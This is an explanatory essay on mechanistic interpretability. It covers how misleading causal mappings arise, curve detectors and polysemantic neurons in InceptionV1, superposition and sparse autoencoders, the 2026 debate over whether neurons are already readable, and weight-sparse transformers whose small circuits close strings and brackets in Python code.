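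One reply is that a real explanation should carry over to new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names, and it failed when they tested it on others. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the mapping is very complicated, because someone who has the mapping can use it to control the network. But they deny that implementation in this sense always explains much. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm, we expect the child to judge pairs of arrows too. A mapping that works like a lookup table gives us no reason to expect a network to handle new cases in this way.

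They also describe a circuit that compares the first pair, never uses the result, and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. A reversible recoding turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm, because the first result and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches. But it would be odd to explain the circuit's answers by a comparison of two results, since it never makes that comparison.

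Another reply is to allow only linear recombinations, such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, but false explanations can still pass. Suppose a language model has one direction in activation space for the gender of a sentence's subject, and another that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Gender has no effect on the verb. "The man" produces the point (−2, −1) and "the woman" produces (2, −1). The verb is plural if the second coordinate is above 0.

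An investigator maps a variable to the diagonal between the two directions, so its value depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The sum is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. To copy the woman's value into the man's sentence, the investigator raises both numbers equally until their sum is 1, which gives (0, 1). The verb then becomes plural, as if the subject's gender controlled it.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a mapping of this kind in a Pythia model, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. They found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, which added two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Interchange interventions appeared to control whether the model carried a 1 to the tens. But removing the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them for addition. Other parts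 of a model can compensate for an ablation, but this is still good evidence that the interventions were misleading. The interventions had also succeeded on examples that weren't used to train the mapping, so generalising to similar cases is not a sufficient test either.

### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Networks that behave identically can have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 networks that learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

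Sun and Toneva developed a way to tell whether two networks work in the same way without first saying how either one works. They treat two interpretations as the same if exactly the same networks implement them, and approximate this as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that seem irrelevant to the task. These variants should share the original's interpretation.
2. Check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original than to those of the other network.
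3. Repeat this with many variants. The score is 1 if they are closer to their own original only half the time, and 0 if they always are.

On the task with two names, pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.73 for Pythia and 0.92 for GPT-2, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier research, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

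The method still faces the problem of multiple circuits, because making the variants requires knowing which components are irrelevant. Chen and colleagues found two nearly separate circuits for this task in GPT-2, so a component outside one circuit may belong to another. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that omitting this level gives absurd results about which interpretations are the same.

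### One list of weights, many descriptions

These results give some support to explaining networks by their weights alone. The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied had tens of thousands of interpretations but only one list of weights. Interpreting it required choosing which units to keep, where to divide their activations and which algorithms to try. The untrained language models show how much a mapping can add that isn't in the network. Listing the weights requires no such choices, and the weights determine which interpretations pass each test. But a unique description, such as a record of every splinter's path when a window breaks, may not be a good explanation.

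*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real mechanism, but interpretability researchers often worry when a method finds a few broad features with some settings and many narrow ones with others. Williams and colleagues reply that both sets may be useful. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, make predictions and intervene, which depends on what we want to know.

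The invented network fits this view. The count explains why (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the same answer. To predict what happens if h2 is stuck at 0, we need the separate labels "at least one" and "both". To find the output when both inputs are 0.3, we need the weights, which give an h1 of 0.6, an h2 of 0 and an output of 1.

This doesn't make every interpretation acceptable. Whatever their purpose, the swapped labels make wrong predictions about interventions that the original labels predict correctly. Méloux and colleagues also anticipated the appeal to different purposes. They fixed both the behaviour to be explained and the kind of simplification, and still found many candidate explanations. Some of these may be compatible, but Williams and colleagues' argument cannot reconcile those that make conflicting predictions.

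Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, that each network has one ideal explanation in terms of its internal computations. They count any other explanation as faithful to the extent that its steps match the activations in each layer. This would exclude many candidates that only give the right output. But if the match has to be exact, the ideal explanation comes close to the complete trace, which they consider a poor explanation.

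*Evaluating Explanations* suggests criteria for choosing between rival explanations, including simplicity and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. Very different explanations could each meet this condition, because it compares each one only with slightly edited versions of itself. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments either.

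A more modest approach is to look for what the surviving explanations have in common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that evidence generally identifies a class of explanations rather than a single one, and that we should look for conclusions that hold for every explanation in the class. In the invented network, both algorithms that pass the test imply that the hidden layer does not distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). We can also see this from the weights, because each hidden unit gives its two inputs equal weight.

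## An image network read neuron by neuron

Méloux and colleagues could list so many explanations of their XOR networks only because the networks were small. With a large network, investigators have to choose which descriptions to try. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI started with single neurons, and spent thousands of hours working out what those in one image classifier respond to. Once they had identified some neurons, they could make sense of many of the weights connecting them. Other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and much of the field took this as a reason to look for better units than neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata argued that he and his colleagues had misread these neurons.

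### InceptionV1

The classifier was InceptionV1, which Google researchers built in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of them dog breeds. Like most image networks of its time, it is convolutional, so each neuron is a small detector applied with the same weights at every position in the picture. The connection from one neuron to a neuron in the next layer is a small grid of weights, often five by five, with one weight for each relative position. If the top-left weight is positive, activity of the earlier neuron up and to the left raises the later neuron's sum.

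In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks. First, the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions in activation space and often to single neurons. Second, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand. Third, similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal, though they had found curve detectors in four image networks.

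### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Ten neurons in layer 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to study these neurons for a week but spent months on them, as they report in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

The researchers first generated images that make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, adjusting the pixels much as training adjusts weights. The images always showed curves, even when the researchers rewarded variety among them. But an image made to produce the strongest response might not be typical of what activates the neuron, so they also looked at ordinary photographs.

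Neuron 379 was responding to the curves in the photographs that most excited it. Many of these photographs showed clocks, so the photographs alone might suggest a clock detector. The group identified the curves by using the weights to calculate how much each earlier neuron contributed to the activation. The calculation is exact because the activation is a weighted sum before the neuron sets negative values to 0.

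Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a suitable curve. The photographs that produced strong responses reliably contained one. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses were to photographs in which he had seen no curve. To judge how much the weak responses matter, the group weighted each response by its size. Suppose a response of 800 occurs once in 1,000 cases and a response of 20 occurs once in 20. The strong responses then add 0.8 to the neuron's average and the weak ones add 1, so neither can be ignored.

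By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. The group attributed the rest to misfires and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Some of the pictures did contain faint curves, but this is a generous reading of nearly half the neuron's activity.

Drawn curves gave clearer results, with responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and angles had less effect than rounded shapes. As a picture rotated, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. The curve detectors left two large gaps in the range of orientations, and other neurons that respond to two orientations at once help fill them. Barely visible changes to a drawing could change a neuron's response by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" describes what these neurons usually do,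 not an exact rule.

### What the weights showed

The layer below, 3a, contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues looked at the grid of weights between one of these and a 3b neuron for the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around them, so the 3b neuron adds up evidence for a curve at a series of points. 3a detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they lower the sum. The pattern is rotated for 3b neurons with other orientations, so one description covers the family.

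This reading depends on knowing what the 3a neurons respond to. For example, a three-by-three grid of weights might have 1 at the top centre, middle left and middle right, and −0.5 in the other six places. If the sending neuron responds to short pieces of arch, a complete arch activates it at the three positive places, for a total of 3. A horizontal line might activate it weakly, at 0.4, along the middle row, for a total of 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the receiving neuron responds mainly to arches. If the sending neuron instead responds to green, the same weights make the receiving neuron respond to green spots arranged in an arch, and a red arch has no effect on it.

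Olah and colleagues say that single weights become meaningful "once you understand what features they're connecting". One could try to gain that understanding without photographs by starting from the pixels, whose meaning we know, and working upwards. The curve detectors are only a few layers up, and Cammarata and colleagues say that they could follow every connection back to the input. In practice, they found out what the neurons do mostly by running images through the network, and then used the weights to check and explain what they had found.

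The grids also only approximate the network's own weights. Where the curve detectors lie, layers connect through a narrow extra layer. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights on either side of it, which ignores the step that sets negative values to 0. They also set aside many small weights whose role they did not understand.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of the network's curve detectors by building their own. They wrote a short program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the algorithm they had found without copying the trained values. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust.

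Writing weights by hand from a description is a harder test than labelling neurons, because nobody could work out which numbers to write down from a vague account. Two different sets of weights fit the same description and detect curves in roughly the same way, so the explanation is not tied to one particular set, and the description keeps much of what makes a difference, as Strevens requires. The loss of robustness suggests that some of what the description leaves out matters too.

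A circuit for dog heads spans four layers. One set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image set to heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. When Olah's group removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. The ablation shows that the detector affects the network's answers, which drawings of curves cannot show.

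### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons were harder to interpret. One in a later layer, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that Olah and colleagues generated for this neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they argued that it was not responding to some subtle property these things share. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

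Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which an investigator cannot consider separately.

Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation for why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by their wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads this car feature across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They called this superposition, and hypothesized that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

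Two neurons, A and B, are enough to represent three features. One later unit detects a dog if A − B exceeds 0.5, another detects a cat if B − A exceeds 0.5, and a third detects a car if A + B exceeds 1.2.

| In the picture | A | B | A − B | B − A | A + B | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | dog |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | cat |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | car |
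| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | car |

The scheme works as long as dogs and cats do not appear together. When they do, the network misses both and detects a car. A larger layer could represent a great many features with little interference, as long as few of them occur at once. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

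Single weights can be misleading in such a network. Neuron A responds to cars and has a weight of 1 into the dog unit, but cars don't push the network towards "dog" because the weight of −1 from B cancels the effect. The total connection from the car feature to the dog unit is 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0. In general, the connection from a direction u in one layer to a direction v in the next is uWvᵀ, where W is the table of weights between the layers.

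### From neurons to learned features

If superposition is common, researchers first have to find the directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each list of the first network's activations as a sum of learned directions, using as few directions as possible. In the example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could be 0.7 of a dog plus 0.7 of a cat, or one car. The car description uses only one direction, so the autoencoder would tend to produce that description if cars were common enough for it to have learned their direction. The learned directions are called features, and researchers label them by looking at what activates them, as they did with neurons.

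*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used this method on the network that Olah's group had studied. Autoencoders trained on 5 billion lists of activations revealed curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered well. So even among the neurons that were easiest to read, studying them one at a time had missed some of the network's curve detectors.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers in 2024 and 2025 became less optimistic about learned features, which had at first looked like the way to explain language models. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the features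 generally did no better than simpler methods. Some researchers turned to training models that would be easier to read from the start, and others to splitting up the weights instead of the activations.

Using learned features also means studying the original network through a second one, the autoencoder. The directions the autoencoder finds depend on its training, its size and how strongly the researchers reward sparseness, none of which are properties of the original network.

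### Neurons again

In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the hidden neurons of language models are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders. Roughly, this means that picking out what matters for a behaviour takes no more neurons than learned features. They used this to trace circuits directly from neuron to neuron, without training an autoencoder first. Even a small circuit is hard to understand, though, if nobody can describe what its neurons do.

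Cammarata, who had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, took up that question on 15 October in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had looked again at the pictures for 4e:55 and concluded that they might all show a V shape, like the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to the *Hindustan Times* (2026), the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each for a pose that dogs, cars and other objects can share.

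Olah and colleagues found some neurons that made sense only in hindsight. For example, some respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, a contrast that often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background.

Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models acquire related meanings one after another during training, which he calls recursive generalization. In an example that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in a review of the essay, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on apparently random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, they turned out to contain words with "pr". On this account, the meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as alike, whereas superposition would put unrelated features together because they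 rarely occur at the same time.

Cammarata supported the essay with audits of two language models. In 2023 he had led a project at OpenAI to automatically label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which provides a comparison. The figures for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles".

| Model | Audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
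| GPT-2 XL | 2023, automated labels | 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026, random sample of 500 neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026, preliminary | about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The figure rose from 1.7% to 70% for the same model. The tools changed, and now include AI models that help with the labelling. The standard for success probably changed too. With a random sample of 500, chance alone would seldom move the 70% by more than about four points. Mowshowitz warns against reading the table as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because those two figures measure different things.

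Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the second model look easier to interpret. A neuron that stands for one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two successes, although it is one unit with two meanings. If 90% of poles are readable and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have two readable poles.

### How much counts as one meaning

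Neel Nanda, who studied the modular addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (*IBTimes UK*, 2026). He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the neurons in the essay still look polysemantic.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as one meaning. If a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata recommends treating them as a group that belongs together. Someone stricter would count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two meanings, regardless of how the second arose. But there is also a factual question of whether the network uses a connection between the meanings or whether a clever observer can always find one.

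Observers are good at finding links between the things a neuron responds to. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that welcomes Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. These seem unrelated until one learns that Italy makes them all. That link could be a real insight into the neuron or a label that fits only this list. To find out, we would have to test the neuron on Italian products that were not on the list, and on shotguns and kiwifruit from other countries.

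The V shape has passed some tests of this kind, since it fits the pool tables and the lack of response to a snail's shell. It accounts less well for the whiskers and furry legs that Olah and colleagues saw in the generated images. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. The revision is a partial concession to the critics, because "V shape" alone is then not a full description.

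The weights could help decide which label is better. If 4e:55 gets most of its input from earlier neurons that respond to converging edges on any object, the new label is a good one. If it gets input from one group of neurons for eyes and whiskers and another for headlights and bumpers, either group may be enough to make it fire, and the old label was more accurate. The outgoing weights could also help, by showing whether later neurons use 4e:55 to detect a shape or combine it with others to separate cats from cars. Olah and colleagues used both incoming and outgoing weights as evidence for the curve detectors.

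Cammarata now emphasizes what a neuron does more than what it responds to. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve, but now thinks of them "more as control flow", letting some signals through and blocking others. If he is right, a neuron's meaning depends on its outgoing weights at least as much as on the pictures or texts that activate it.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear main meaning. He worries that investigators may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything it does. A neuron for pointed objects could also serve some dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. In the small XOR network, for example, one hidden unit detects "at least one" and the other detects "both", but together they compute "exactly one". GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons,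 so nobody can check every combination.

Cammarata's essay offers a partial answer. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved word limits what the others can be, and argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for something vague like deception. The crossword comparison is plausible for mistakes in single labels, because a wrong label should clash with its neighbours. It is less reassuring for combinations that occur rarely, because there may be no neighbouring evidence to expose a mistake. He calls his view a working hypothesis and has promised a companion paper with more detail on larger models.

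### What readable neurons would prove

If Cammarata is mostly right, we can explain a network well in terms of its own units, without training a second network to find other terms. The connections between those units would be the original network's weights, which would suit people who want explanations to stay close to the weights.

A list with a label for every neuron would still be an intermediate description. People proposed the label "responds to V shapes" for neuron 4e:55 after looking at pictures, and it is not written anywhere in the neuron's weights. Without such labels, a grid of weights between two neurons shows only that one raises or lowers the other. The labels also compress the network a great deal. GPT-2 XL would have one for roughly every 5,000 parameters. But a list of 307,200 labels is much too long to explain any particular answer, and someone would still have to find the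 few neurons that answer depends on.

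## Transformers trained to have few non-zero weights

In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording argued that a network trained on a complicated task may have no short description. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI tried to make shorter descriptions possible by training networks so that nearly all of their weights ended up at zero.

### Why a trained network may have no short description

Lillicrap and Kording start by comparing two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go. However many rules a player of Go knows, the remaining ones still make a great deal of difference. Their argument about networks then goes roughly like this:

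1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. A network that does a complicated task well must contain the information that the task requires.
3. Most of this information comes from the world and cannot be compressed much. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and children and clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies these facts.
4. A compact description of the trained network would therefore omit much of what the network needs to work.
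5. The architecture, the objective and the learning rule do have compact descriptions, so these are what we can hope to understand.

As evidence, they report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. Nobody could understand the compressed networks either. They also reject a comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas every cell in a brain may be different.

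The argument is persuasive for whole networks but weaker for single behaviours. A telephone directory is hard to compress, but it is easy to explain how to look up a number in it. Likewise, a network may use many weights to store facts about balloons but only a few steps to retrieve them. We understand the learning rule, but it doesn't explain why a particular model closes a quotation with one mark rather than another.

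Lillicrap and Kording say they would be proved wrong by an intermediate language in which people could write a powerful network directly, without training it. Cammarata's group did this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which are a small part of that network. A weaker finding, that single behaviours have short and accurate descriptions, would limit Lillicrap and Kording's argument to the network as a whole.

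### Holding weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, looked for such descriptions in transformers that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in Python code. They trained the models as follows:

1. Make an ordinary training update to all the weights.
2. In each table of weights, keep the largest ones, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
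3. Repeat, keeping fewer and fewer weights over roughly the first half of training, then hold the number fixed.

For example, if a table held only 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, and the limit was two non-zero weights, it would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each unit therefore has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units, as in superposition.

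Gao and colleagues made one large exception by giving the models a full table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it, so that the sparse weights would not have to store this information. With 2,048 possible tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each entry is easy to interpret.

They then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and pruned the model separately for each one. They gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a hidden unit, a channel inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the list of numbers that the layers share. Gradient descent set the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to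 giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The size of a circuit is the number of non-zero weights between its nodes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

### Nine weights that close a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine weights. It uses five channels of the shared list:

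1. Channels 205 and 207 carry the two kinds of opening mark.
2. Two hidden units in the first layer convert these into two other signals. Channel 985 is positive for either mark, while channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention layer compares a number from the final token, called its query, with a number from each earlier token, called its key. The key comes from channel 985, so the final token attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
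4. The attention layer copies the value in channel 460 from the opening mark to channel 83 of the final token, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Invented, rounder weights make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose hidden unit D fires for a double mark and hidden unit S for a single mark, each through an incoming weight of 1. Both write to channel 985 with a weight of 1. D writes to channel 460 with a weight of 1, and S with a weight of −1.

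| Token | D | S | Channel 985 (D + S) | Channel 460 (D − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single mark | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other three of the six weights, also equal to 1, connect channel 985 to the key, channel 460 to the value that attention copies, and the copied value to channel 83. If the final token's query is always 6, the opening mark scores 6 and every other token scores 0. Attention gives each token a share proportional to e^s, where s is its score, and e^6 is about 403. Among ten tokens, the opening mark gets 403/412, or 98%, of the attention. Channel 83 receives 0.98 if the opening mark is double and −0.98 if it is single.

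The trained values are less tidy. In Gao and colleagues' diagram, the six weights in the first layer lie between −0.23 and 0.18, and the three in the attention layer are −2.5, 1.56 and 4. The diagram also shows biases of 0.2 and 6. The nine weights exclude those that put the marks into channels 205 and 207 and those that turn channel 83 into a prediction.

Gao and colleagues found that the circuit's nodes are sufficient for the task, since they still do it almost perfectly when every other node is frozen at its average. The nodes are also necessary, since performance collapses when only they are frozen. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) claims that the exact connections in the diagram are also sufficient and necessary.

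The explanation treats the query as constant. In a test of this assumption, fixing the query at one value throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing it. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good simplification, but not an exact one.

### Predicting mistakes

Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and compares the average to a threshold.

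Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after ten tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both lists. After 40 tokens the average is 0.05, and the model closes only one. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should cause the model to write two closing brackets when the list needs one.

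Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input, and the model made both mistakes. It made the mistake with long lists even without pruning. These results are better evidence for the description of the circuit than a good score on the original task, because they could predict from it which new inputs would cause mistakes.

This circuit was harder to isolate than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left 59 other components out of their description, which have another 1,217 connections. They also removed some nodes by hand that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. In the string circuit, the two hidden units and the attention channels have only 41 connections in total, nine of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think someone could understand the string circuit just by following the connections, without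 examples of the task.

### Circuits that pruning creates

The pruning may produce circuits that the full model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and again found that their circuits were mostly smaller than a dense model's. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about ten nodes. No one would expect the model to have learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled that circuit from parts that normally do other things.

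Some nodes also changed roles. After pruning, one node indicated whether a sentence was a question, which it hadn't done before. In another experiment, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people. Drori pruned it using only sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person works equally well. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

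Drori stresses that the pruning is at fault, not sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The results therefore don't refute the string circuit, which also passed the necessity test. But they make the 16-fold difference in size less impressive, since a small circuit that does the task may not be the one the model uses.

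Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and nodes outside the circuit must be able to take any value they have on ordinary text without affecting the result. To approximate the first requirement, they allowed each node only two values. This worked for some tasks but not for others, partly because some nodes carry information in how active they are. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels.

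### One weight at a time

A different approach avoids choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked of single weights when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied and calculated

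recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_0) / (L_removed − L_0),

where L_0 is the original loss, L_removed the loss without the weight, and L_rule the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and if it applied to no more than half the text.

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters only at the words "import" and "from". Restoring it at those words recovered 100% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights whose rule held reliably on ten new samples of text.

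| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable rule. More than 15% may have a simple role, because the rules were only allowed to refer to nearby tokens and not, for example, to whether a word means a person. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does.

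Still, weights can add detail to a label based on activations. One hidden unit in the Python model responds mainly to numbers, so someone who looked only at its activations might label it "detects digits". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a separate rule for each of its nine non-zero incoming weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits.

### Why these weights are readable

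In the string circuit, a list of weights comes closer to being an explanation than in any larger network so far. The list is short, each weight connects two named things, and its sign shows whether one raises or lowers the other. Some of the names could even come from the weights. The embedding table shows which tokens write to channels 205 and 207, and the vocabulary identifies those tokens, so nobody had to collect photographs as they did for the curve detectors.

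A small change to the simplified circuit shows how much its explanation depends on the choice of channels. If we replace the signals in channels 985 and 460, a and t, with u = 0.6a + 0.8t and v = −0.8a + 0.6t, the attention layer can still recover the old signals exactly, since a = 0.6u − 0.8v and t = 0.8u + 0.6v. The circuit's output for each input is unchanged, and it has 11 weights instead of nine. But u is 1.4 for a double mark and −0.2 for a single one, while v is −0.2 for a double mark and −1.4 for a single one, so neither channel means "any quotation mark" or "which kind" any more.

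Both lists of weights determine the behaviour equally well, but only the original is easy to understand, because its channels line up with properties we can name. Training produced this alignment with only a limit on the number of connections and no reward for nameable properties. The original list is therefore not a good explanation merely because it is a list of weights. Once we have named the channels, though, the weights help explain the behaviour, because we can see from them how one property leads to the next.

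This partly answers Lillicrap and Kording. Nine weights and a few labels explain how the model closes a string, and the explanation held up in several tests. But Gao and colleagues compared sparse models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million non-zero weights, and interpreted circuits for only three simple tasks, spending about a day on each. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and say that some may have no simple description. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* is more hopeful, and cites the sparse circuits as progress towards fully understanding how networks work.

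### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because more possible connections are available during training.

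Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Even GPT-2 XL has far more non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that keeping circuits understandable beyond that scale is still difficult.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips multiply full blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a block save no work. An H100 chip's block-multiplying circuits do about 16 times as many operations per second as its other circuits. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never match the efficiency of dense ones. In a comment titled *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team accepts "a terrible cost" because sparse weights guarantee that features have few connections, with no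 stray ones between unrelated features.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many hidden units are active at once instead of how many weights are non-zero. Most units in its models have one clear meaning, and moderately wider layers can make up for the loss in performance.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

If large sparse models are impractical, small ones are useful mainly for understanding dense models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two directly by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates activations between them. Training rewarded the sparse model and the bridges for matching the dense model's predictions, even when a calculation began in one model and ended in the other.

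They then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they shifted the channel for the type of mark towards its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

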